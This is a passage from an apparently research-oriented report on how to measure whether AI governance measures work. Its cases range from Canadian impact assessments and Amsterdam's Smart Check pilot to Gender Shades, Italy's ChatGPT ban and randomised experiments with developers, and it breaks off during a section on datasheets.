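Around 2022, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that departments had published only five assessments. Another government body had counted more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20 alone. The gap between these numbers doesn't measure non-compliance, because many of those projects were at an early stage or made no decisions about the public, and the directive covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020. But Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the policy, also thought that some departments might not have heard of the directive.

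Departments published some assessments only after the systems were in use. The directive had never set a deadline for publication, and the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for violating it. The reviewers recommended requiring publication before launch, and the 2023 version requires this.

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the number of published assessments had risen to 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Nobody outside government can say how many there should have been. The government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in it, 86% of them for internal use. But a tool listed as internal may still fall under the directive if, for example, officials use it to sort visa applications, so neither the full 409 nor the remaining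 14% is the right number to compare with the 22 assessments.

In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa suggested linking each system in the register to its assessment. If departments also had to explain why a system had no assessment, anyone could work out the compliance rate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2nd What We Heard Report* says that some of the people and organisations the government consulted asked for open data on compliance.

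Even full compliance data would not show whether assessments led departments to alter or stop any systems. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, but they publish only the second version. If a department redesigns a system because of the first assessment, the public sees only the redesigned system. If it abandons the project, it doesn't have to publish anything.

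The assessments have given some outsiders new information. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, told Kaye that he was surprised when the immigration department published an analysis by gender and age alongside its assessment of a tool for sorting work permit applications. It helped lawyers learn that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

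Applicants seem to get less out of these documents than lawyers do. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the published assessment and expert review of a visa-sorting system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The applicants were still comparing their own cases to work out how the department made decisions, and many of them worried about waiting, which the assessment did not adequately cover. The study shows that publishing an assessment is not enough to make a system understandable to everyone it affects. It can't show how common these problems are, because people who post about their visas are probably more confused or anxious than most applicants.

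### When every author has to write one

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. Authors had to consider harms as well as benefits, though they could write that the question did not apply to their work.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analysed a sample of these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied a good deal in how specific they were. A statement that better algorithms could be misused is true of almost any paper and commits its author to nothing. Ashurst and colleagues, who collected the full set of statements, concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance.

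Timing also limited what the requirement could do, because most authors wrote their statements after finishing the research. Reflection could change their next project but hardly the one they were submitting. The statements can't show whether it changed later projects, because an author who dropped a harmful idea would have written no paper, and so no statement, about it.

The ethics review that NeurIPS ran alongside the requirement provides better evidence of change. The conference's programme chairs reported that 13 papers, out of more than 9,000 submissions, went to ethics reviewers. The chairs rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some authors only had to rewrite their impact statements, but others had to change the work itself, for instance by removing a problematic dataset. These changes happened because the chairs could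 reject the papers, and the statement alone might not have produced them. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist the following year.

### AstraZeneca's audit

Companies rarely let researchers watch an audit from the inside, but the drug company AstraZeneca let Mökander and Floridi follow it for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an audit against its own AI ethics principles. The researchers sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022).

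AstraZeneca's internal audit team coordinated the audit and hired an outside firm to carry it out. Over 14 weeks in late 2021, the auditors examined the company's procedures and looked at selected projects in depth. They questioned staff and read documentation, but did not test any AI systems. The audit still took about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

Much of the difficulty was in deciding what to audit. One manager insisted that their team didn't use AI, only statistical methods that had long been standard in the industry. AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which projects to examine. Managers could have unintentionally steered them towards the tidiest ones.

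The auditors also couldn't see how outside suppliers had trained the systems that AstraZeneca bought. An employee who was asked about one system's training data replied, "I don't know to be honest." Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company holds only its own systems to its principles, staff may send their riskier projects to suppliers.

The clearest sign of an effect came before the auditors arrived. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because an audit was coming, and parts of the company set up procedures to have something to show the auditors. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was taking up too much attention, and had to remind the team that the audit was not the reason for doing the work. Because this was a complaint, it is fairly convincing evidence that the audit changed what people did. But the changes were mostly to procedures, and Mökander and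 Floridi deliberately did not try to measure whether the company's AI systems behaved differently.

AstraZeneca also paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the university administered the money. A companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), covers two years of the same programme, and some of its co-authors helped to run that programme. A company that invites researchers in probably expects reasonably favourable findings, though neither arrangement makes the findings wrong, and the researchers did report plenty of problems.

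A case study of one willing company is enough to show that an audit like this is possible, what it costs and what difficulties arise. AstraZeneca wanted the audit and had long experience of documenting the safety of its products. If it struggled to list its AI systems, other large companies with less experience probably would too. A small firm with one product might find an audit much easier. The case provides little evidence about companies that a regulator forces into an audit, because their managers would have more reason to hide problems.

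### Do the fixes work?

For *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, a Future of Privacy Forum report, Berrick (2024) consulted more than 60 companies about their impact assessments. The Forum is a nonprofit with corporate members. Many of the companies consulted had trouble getting information from suppliers, as AstraZeneca did. Many also found it hard to tell whether their safeguards had reduced a risk to an acceptable level.

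Some harms have no agreed measure, and testing conditions differ from actual use. In Berrick's example, a company tests a chatbot, adds a safeguard and finds that the chatbot then produces far fewer stereotypes. The improvement may not last once the public uses the chatbot, because people will ask it things that the testers did not. An assessment that lists the safeguard as "implemented" is accurate, but stereotypes may be as common as before.

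Berrick also found that risk managers who call a use of AI very risky may meet resistance, and their leaders may ask them to manage the risk instead. A long list of safeguards in an assessment could therefore mean that the company took a warning seriously or that it overruled one, and only the earlier drafts would show which. The report gives few counts, so it is hard to know how common this is. Companies that attend a workshop on impact assessments are also likely to be better prepared than most.

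### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government found out whether its fix worked by trying the system on real people before adopting it. The system, a model called Smart Check, scored welfare applications to help decide which ones to investigate for possible fraud or error. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, documented the project in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

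Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, using a system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Amsterdam's developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city consulted outside experts, tested the model for bias, and asked a council that represents welfare recipients for its view. The council opposed the project.

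In tests on past cases, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Leaving nationality out had not prevented this, because other characteristics can carry much of the same information. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In one standard version of the method, each case gets this weight:

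Weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the outcome) / share of cases with both

Suppose the city has 1,000 past investigations, half of them of Dutch nationals. Investigators found a problem in 200 of the 500 Dutch cases and 300 of the 500 non-Dutch cases. A non-Dutch case with a problem gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3, or about 0.83, and one without a problem gets 1.25. These weights are swapped for Dutch cases. After weighting, both groups have a problem rate of 50%, so the model is less likely to use anything associated with foreign nationality as a sign of a problem.

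In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting largely closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But when the city piloted the model on new applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at identifying the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project.

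A reversal like this can happen if new applicants differ from the people in old investigations, whom officials had chosen because they already looked suspicious. A small pilot can also show a gap by chance, as can a small audit of hiring software.

### Did the assessment fail?

Smart Check failed to produce a fair and useful model, but the process for deciding whether Amsterdam should use the model seems to have worked, because the city found the problems during a pilot and stopped. The pilot mattered most because, without it, the earlier safeguards and the corrected results on past cases would have given the city a favorable assessment of a model that didn't work.

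It is less clear that the bias findings caused the decision. The model was no better than the caseworkers, which would have been reason enough to drop it, and its opponents included representatives of welfare recipients. To separate these explanations, a researcher would want to know what officials would have done with a model that was equally biased but much better at finding fraud.

Stopping Smart Check also reduces harm only if the alternative is better. Caseworkers continued to decide whom to investigate, and they can be biased too. If they wrongly investigate as many people as Smart Check would have, ending the project saved money but did not protect applicants.

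If a launch counts as success because the assessment must have made the system safe, and a cancellation counts as success because the assessment caught a bad system, no result can count against the assessment. A city can avoid this by writing down before the pilot which results would make it stop, such as a gap of a certain size between groups or a lower hit rate than caseworkers achieve. It should also look at good projects that an assessment delayed or stopped, since those losses count against the assessment.

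### Records that would make an effect testable

Canada could learn a lot by keeping and publishing both the design and launch versions of each assessment, so that researchers could see which answers changed. But the questionnaire is public, so a sensible team will read it before designing anything, and the first version will already reflect some of its effect. Dated design drafts from before the team read the questionnaire would help capture that earlier effect.

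An answer in an assessment can change without any change to the system. Each finding should have a number, and developers should cite it when they alter the software, the training data or the rules for staff. Most software teams already keep a dated history of their changes, so this would add little work. The history would also provide evidence for process tracing.

Studies of impact assessments can easily miss abandoned projects, which may be the most important evidence. Suppose assessments lead a government to drop 15 dangerous systems out of 100 it had planned, and change nothing about the other 85. A researcher who has only the 85 published assessments will find no effect. To prevent this error, departments would need to register every project when it starts and record when and why any project stops. They should record the reason at the time, because a manager who ran out of money may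 later cite ethical concerns instead.

None of this would show whether harm fell unless someone measured it. Canada's directive already requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are, but a system can process applications quickly while wrongly refusing many of them. Departments could recheck a random sample of decisions and publish the error rates for different groups. For comparison, they would need the same figures for officials making those decisions, collected before the system takes over.

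## Before-and-after comparisons and natural experiments

Some researchers have measured the same outcome before and after someone introduced a governance measure, and a few also had a comparison group.

### The companies that Gender Shades named

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The audit, called Gender Shades, used pictures of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with darker and lighter skin. All three programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on anyone else. The auditors sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

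Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on the three companies' newer versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the percentage of faces each program got wrong.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
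| IBM, 2017 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| IBM, 2018 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Face++, 2017 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| Face++, 2018 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Microsoft, 2018 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Amazon, 2018 | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Kairos, 2018 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

All three named companies improved a lot, although IBM's program still got one in six darker-skinned women wrong.

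The timing and the companies' own statements suggest that the audit contributed to this. IBM released its new version 66 days after the auditors sent out their results, Microsoft 189 days after, and Megvii 190. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, though a company might cite a famous audit to get credit for an update it had already planned. Microsoft also described changing its training data and tests so that its program would work comparably well across skin tones, which the audit had found it did not. The audit probably influenced what Microsoft worked on, and perhaps how soon.

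### The missing baseline

The results for Amazon and Kairos don't establish that companies improve only when an auditor names them. Both did worse on darker-skinned women in 2018 than any of the named companies, but nobody had tested them on these photographs in 2017. Without that baseline, the study is not a difference-in-differences, because no change was measured for the unnamed companies that could be subtracted from the change for the named ones.

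If Kairos misclassified 40% of darker-skinned women in 2017, it improved about as much as IBM without being named, but if it misclassified 23%, it hardly improved at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

The two companies would have been an imperfect comparison group even with a baseline. The researchers chose Kairos partly because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades, so the audit may have affected it too. If the publicity also pushed unnamed companies to improve, a comparison with them would understate the audit's effect.

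General technical progress could explain some of the improvement, since 15 months passed between the tests. Most of the gains were among darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, but this is weak evidence against general progress. The programs already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men in 2017, so any improvement had to be in other groups. IBM cut its error rate by 95% for darker-skinned men and by only 51% for darker-skinned women.

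The companies might also have improved mainly on this particular test. The auditors had not given them the photographs, but had published enough detail for anyone to assemble a similar set. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM's figure was lower largely because it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini's method has a milder form of the same problem, because it left out any face that a program failed to detect.

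Improving a company's software for guessing people's sex also doesn't make its other face software fairer. In 2019, NIST, the American standards agency, tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, they falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. A false match can do more harm than a wrong guess about someone's sex, for instance if it leads police to arrest the wrong person.

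The companies' efforts to fix the problem could also cause new harm that error rates would not show. IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the consent of the people in them.

Nobody can now repeat the test on IBM's product, because the company left the face recognition market in June 2020. Amazon paused police use of its product the same month. Both decisions came during large protests against racism, so it is hard to say how much the earlier audits contributed.

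### How often audits have consequences

Gender Shades is famous partly because companies responded to it, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens after an audit. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022 and also reviewed audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They looked for documented consequences, such as a fine or a change to a product, and counted even press coverage of a neglected harm. They concluded that only some of the audits led to accountability, and the impact of academic audits was often unclear.

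This should not be read as a failure rate, because some of the 341 papers are about how to audit and include no audit. Companies also rarely explain why they changed a product, so some audits may have had effects that were never made public.

Some of the clearest successes came from people who could take an organisation to court. Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit, challenged an algorithm that graded school-leavers and another that sorted visa applications, and the government dropped both. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) concludes more optimistically from the same review that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions and changes. Its example is the fine Britain's data protection regulator imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data.

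These cases fit the idea that audits work when someone can enforce their findings, but they don't establish it. Lawyers choose cases they think they can win, and regulators are more likely to publicise an investigation that ends in a fine. Other people may also be pushing for the same result. When the British government abandoned the grading algorithm in 2020, students had been protesting in the streets, and the government might have given in even without a legal challenge.

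### Adding model cards to popular models

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied model cards on Hugging Face, introducing a measure themselves and including a comparison group from the start. In October 2022, about 43% of models there had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This doesn't show that cards attract users, since developers of popular models have more reason to write them.

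To separate the two explanations, one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that previously had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart, and chose 92 similar models for comparison. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

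| | Models given a card | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| First batch (26 cards) | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second batch (16 cards) | +29.0% | No significant change |

The cards made no visible difference in the first batch. In the second, the 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from about 11% to 47%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within the three weeks after both batches and would have affected the comparison models too. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that became popular for other reasons could have produced much of the increase. The researchers recommend larger, randomised studies.

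Even a reliable 29% increase in downloads would be weak evidence about safety. A good card should put some people off. If it warns that a medical model is unsuitable for diagnosis, a clinic looking for a diagnostic tool should not download the model. A card could also make a risky model easier to use, which would increase both downloads and harm. More downloads would show that developers benefit from documenting their models, which might persuade more of them to do it. To learn about safety, researchers would have to find out what people did with the models, such as how often they used one for a purpose that its card ruled out.

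Comparing documentation from different years can also mislead. Liang and colleagues used a keyword search on 32,111 model cards, many for obscure models, and found an evaluation section in only 15%. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of a later sample of 100 cards included evaluation metrics. Documentation may have improved, but most of the difference could come from how each study chose cards and counted evaluation content.

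### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the ban came with little warning and applied in only one country, researchers could treat it as a natural experiment.

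Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after. They classed users who opened their accounts in 2017 or later as less experienced.

Less experienced Italians became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from about 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The increase in output was only just distinguishable from chance, but the increase in accepted changes was much clearer. More experienced users produced about as much as before, though they seem to have resolved fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty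 answers had been wasting beginners' time, but say that the tool may simply have distracted them.

The first version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had a very different main result. In a smaller sample of professional developers, output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. The ban was the same in both versions, so the results of even a good natural experiment can depend on whom researchers study and how they measure the outcome.

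Many Italians also seem to have evaded the ban. Google searches for VPNs and use of the Tor network, both of which can hide a user's location, jumped in the days after the ban began. The study therefore estimates the effect of making ChatGPT harder to reach rather than unavailable.

None of these results show whether the ban protected anyone's privacy, which was its purpose. Changes in output show some of the ban's side effects, good or bad, and evasion shows how well it blocked access. A privacy benefit would be something like less misuse of personal data, which neither version measured. Comparing countries might not reveal that benefit anyway, because OpenAI may have responded by improving privacy for all its users, just as a vendor audited in New York may fix its software for every customer.

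### Testing for parallel trends

Like the World Bank's example of business profits, the Italian estimate assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the measure. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. In general:

Estimated effect = true effect + (change the affected group would have had anyway − change in the comparison group)

The part in brackets is zero if the assumption holds. Suppose less experienced Italians would have become two points more active that week even without the ban, perhaps to finish work before Easter, while users elsewhere would not. The estimate would still be two points, even though the ban had no effect.

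Researchers can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant difference in trends among less experienced users before the ban, although they could easily have missed one with four days of noisy data.

Another check is to look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier, and again for the week before Easter in 2022. Neither test reproduced the pattern they had found. The second test is especially useful because the real ban also began just before Easter. If Italians usually worked differently at that time of year, the same pattern should have appeared in 2022. The results also held when the researchers left out each comparison country in turn.

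These checks make the estimate more credible, but they can't rule out some other event that affected only Italian programmers that week. *Beyond Code* (2025) helps with this by comparing developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. A change caused by the ban should fade once people get ChatGPT back. An unrelated event would be unlikely to start and stop on the same dates as the ban.

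### State laws on AI in election campaigns

American states offer more recent natural experiments. Twenty-six of them passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require a label on it. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber collected websites, emails and social media posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025, and used AI detectors to estimate how much of this material was AI-generated. They compared candidates in states where a law was in force to candidates in the same states before the law, and to candidates in other states in the same year.

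Gueorguieva and colleagues found no measurable difference overall. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content where a state law applied, but candidates for state and local office did not. They caution that the federal result isn't evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Even if the laws had no effect, three independent tests, one for each level of office, would produce at least one "significant" result about 14% of the time.

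Another model in the same study shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It adjusted less fully for lasting differences between states, and it estimated that candidates in states with a prohibition had about 15% more AI content than those in states with no law. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the laws had backfired.

The study also measured something much broader than what the laws restrict. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and usually only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. If a campaign stopped making fake videos of its opponent but still used a chatbot to write its website, the law would have worked, but the campaign's score would barely change. For the same reason, the researchers' finding that 505 posts with images flagged by the detector had no AI labels does not mean there were 505 violations.

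The image detector may also have made too many mistakes to reveal a small effect. The researchers tested it on 340 images that an earlier study had labelled, half of them as AI-generated. False alarms made up 5.2% of this sample, or about 10% of the images that were not AI-generated. The detector flagged only 6.1% of the campaigns' images, so false alarms could account for most or even all of the flagged images. If false alarms are equally common in every state, they make any real difference between states harder to see.

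### Firms that prepare early

A difference-in-differences comparison also needs a "before" period in which the measure had not yet affected anyone. Such a period was easy to find in Italy because the ban was sudden, but firms usually hear about a law long before it takes effect. Suppose a state passes a law on loan software in January 2025 that takes effect in January 2026, and a neighbouring state does nothing. The table shows the share of creditworthy applicants whom lenders refuse.

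| | 2024, before the law | 2025, law passed | 2026, law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| Neighbouring state | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The law has reduced wrongful refusals by four percentage points, but lenders made most of the improvement while preparing for it, so a researcher who compares 2026 with 2025 will find an effect of only one point. Checking for parallel trends with a neighbouring state may mislead the researcher further. Refusal rates in the two states were already diverging in 2025, so the researcher might reject the neighbour as an unfair comparison, although that divergence is part of the law's effect.

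Anticipation can also make a useless law look effective. If lenders rush out poorly tested software before the deadline, wrongful refusals might rise from 10% to 13% in 2025 and fall back to 10% in 2026. Comparing those two years would suggest that the law cut wrongful refusals by three percentage points, when it had only caused a temporary increase.

Firms do react to AI laws before those laws apply. In 2024, Meta said it would not release an advanced model in the EU, a decision that *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) attributes to regulatory uncertainty in a policy environment shaped by the AI Act. The Act's first provisions did not apply until February 2025, but a study that began its "before" period in late 2024 would have missed this response.

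Delays can make the problem worse by giving people more time to react before a measure takes effect. Berkeley, California, banned software that recommends rents to landlords, and the software company RealPage sued in April 2025, before the ban took effect. According to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025), the city then paused the ban until March 2026. Landlords had most of a year to stop using the software, or to raise rents while they still could. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists different start dates for other cities' bans, including February 2025 in Philadelphia and March 2026 in Minneapolis. A researcher could compare the early cities with the later ones, but only for the months before landlords in the later cities began to prepare.

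The usual solution, as with New York's hiring law, is to use records from before firms expected the law. This is difficult for AI because the products change quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, so a baseline from before the proposal would leave out most of the products people now worry about.

Dated records of what developers changed could help show when they began to respond. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines references to the Act on Hugging Face, including in the short descriptions that developers write when they alter a model's files. If many of these changes came before a provision took effect, researchers would know to start their baseline earlier. This approach would still miss developers who changed something without mentioning the law or decided not to release a model.

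## Randomised experiments with developers and auditors

Researchers who decide who gets a measure don't have to guess when people began preparing for it. Assigning the measure at random also avoids the self-selection that made it hard to learn anything from startups that had chosen to adopt principles. A few research groups have run such experiments on programmers, testing a code of ethics, reminders about bias and documents that describe training data. Others have tested auditors on AI models in which the researchers had planted flaws. The settings are mostly artificial, because a questionnaire or a homework exercise is much easier to assign at random than a company's ethics policy.

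### A code of ethics for programmers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant to help people who work in computing make decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it does, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018). The study was about software in general, not AI.

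Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was built on the ACM code. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The control group learned only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

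In one scenario that professionals responded to, a developer could either download data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at work.

| | Download the data | Unsure | Stay late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown the code (49 people) | 5 (10%) | 3 (6%) | 41 (84%) |
| Control group (56 people) | 6 (11%) | 3 (5%) | 47 (84%) |

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they left out two students who had hardly looked at the code.

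The experiment compared the code with a general statement about ethics rather than with no statement. If any mention of ethics makes people answer more carefully, both groups would have improved and the comparison would not show that improvement. Almost all the professionals (100 of 105) also thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, so they may not have needed much persuading.

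### How large an effect the study could have found

The study could easily have missed a useful effect because its groups were small, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Suppose half the professionals in the control group choose a particular action. The smallest difference that the study would detect 80% of the time is roughly:

Detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 49 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 56) ≈ 0.27

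The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance. To give the study that 80% chance, the code would have to change the share choosing that action by about 27 percentage points, for example from 50% to 77%. If it changed the share by only 10 points, the study would miss the effect more than 80% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would require nearly 400 people in each group.

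This calculation treats the scenario as the only one tested. With 11 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would occur 43% of the time. McNamara and colleagues corrected for this by making the tests stricter. If the code affected only one scenario, the effect would have to be about 36 points for the study to detect it 80% of the time with the stricter tests.

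The correction changed the result for one scenario, about intellectual property. Among the professionals, 71% of those shown the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 50% of the control group. By the study's test, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so it would have counted as significant if the researchers had asked just that question. But with 11 scenarios, the probability that at least one stands out this much by chance is about 23%. The students' answers also suggest the gap was due to chance, since 45% of those shown the code chose the same action, compared with 47% of the control group.

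A study that finds no effect shows that there is none only if its confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude any effect worth having. In the hard-drive scenario, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points fewer downloads to 11 more. Since 11% of the control group would have downloaded the data, the code could have eliminated this choice or doubled it. The study is reasonable evidence that the code doesn't greatly change people's answers to a questionnaire, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

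The researchers could have learned more from the same people by giving each person a single score for all 11 scenarios, because an average of 11 answers varies less by chance than one answer does. To do this, they would have had to decide beforehand which action in each scenario was more ethical. They didn't need to decide this for the tests they ran, because they tested only whether the answers differed, so even a significant difference would not have shown an improvement.

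One of McNamara and colleagues' findings was statistically significant, but it came from comparing groups that had not been randomly assigned. One scenario resembled Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build the software, while other students were more willing to. The researchers suggest that news stories might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. They may be right, but students who follow corporate scandals may also care more about ethics to begin with. Even in a randomised experiment, randomisation guards against such prior differences only when comparing the randomly assigned groups.

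### Reminders, guidance and better data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) measured what engineers built rather than what they said they would do. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of information found in a job application, then used it to predict scores for 20,000 people. Around 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers hired online. The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups.

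| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Unrepresentative | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

The unrepresentative data was skewed against women, according to the trial's registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019). The researchers knew everyone's actual test score, so they could check each prediction. They also had the programs score pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's gender.

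The experiment's statistical power depends mainly on the number of engineers, which was 400, or about 100 per group. Their programs made 8.2 million predictions, but a mistake in one program can affect all 20,000 of its predictions.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' effort, because those with better data spent more hours on the task. The researchers also randomised incentives, such as the accuracy students needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn. Engineers with better data responded more to these incentives. A company that wants fairer software may therefore get more from paying for good data than from trying to change its engineers' attitudes, and good data might also make the engineers try harder.

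The reminder made the predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance and not their bias. The two are different parts of the same error:

Average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a woman's true score is 260 and two engineers' programs each predict it.

| | Predictions | Average | Bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reminder | 230 and 270 | 250 | −10 | 400 | 500 |
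| With a reminder | 245 and 255 | 250 | −10 | 25 | 125 |

In this example, the reminder cuts the average squared error by three quarters, but the programs still underrate her by 10 points on average. If they underrate women in general, an employer who ranks applicants by predicted score will keep passing over women who deserve an interview. A researcher who measured only accuracy might conclude that the reminder had solved the problem.

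Engineers who understood the technical guidance wrote less biased programs. But most engineers didn't follow it, and the group given the guidance, taken as a whole, wrote worse programs than the group given only the reminder. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable because engineers were assigned to them at random. Chance did not decide who understood the guidance, and the engineers who did may have been more skilled and might have written less biased programs anyway. The result for the whole group also matters more to a company thinking of circulating such a paper, since it can't count on its engineers to follow the advice.

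The experiment also provides evidence on whether companies can reduce bias by hiring a more diverse group of engineers. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. However, two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's gave better results than averaging those of two men's programs. The researchers could not assign gender at random, so some other difference between the men and women might explain this.

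### Datasheets

A datasheet is a standard document that describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems.

Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. All of them received 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that most of the people in them appeared to be white and male. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they worked, and Boyd then interviewed them, asking directly about ethics only at the end.

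| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

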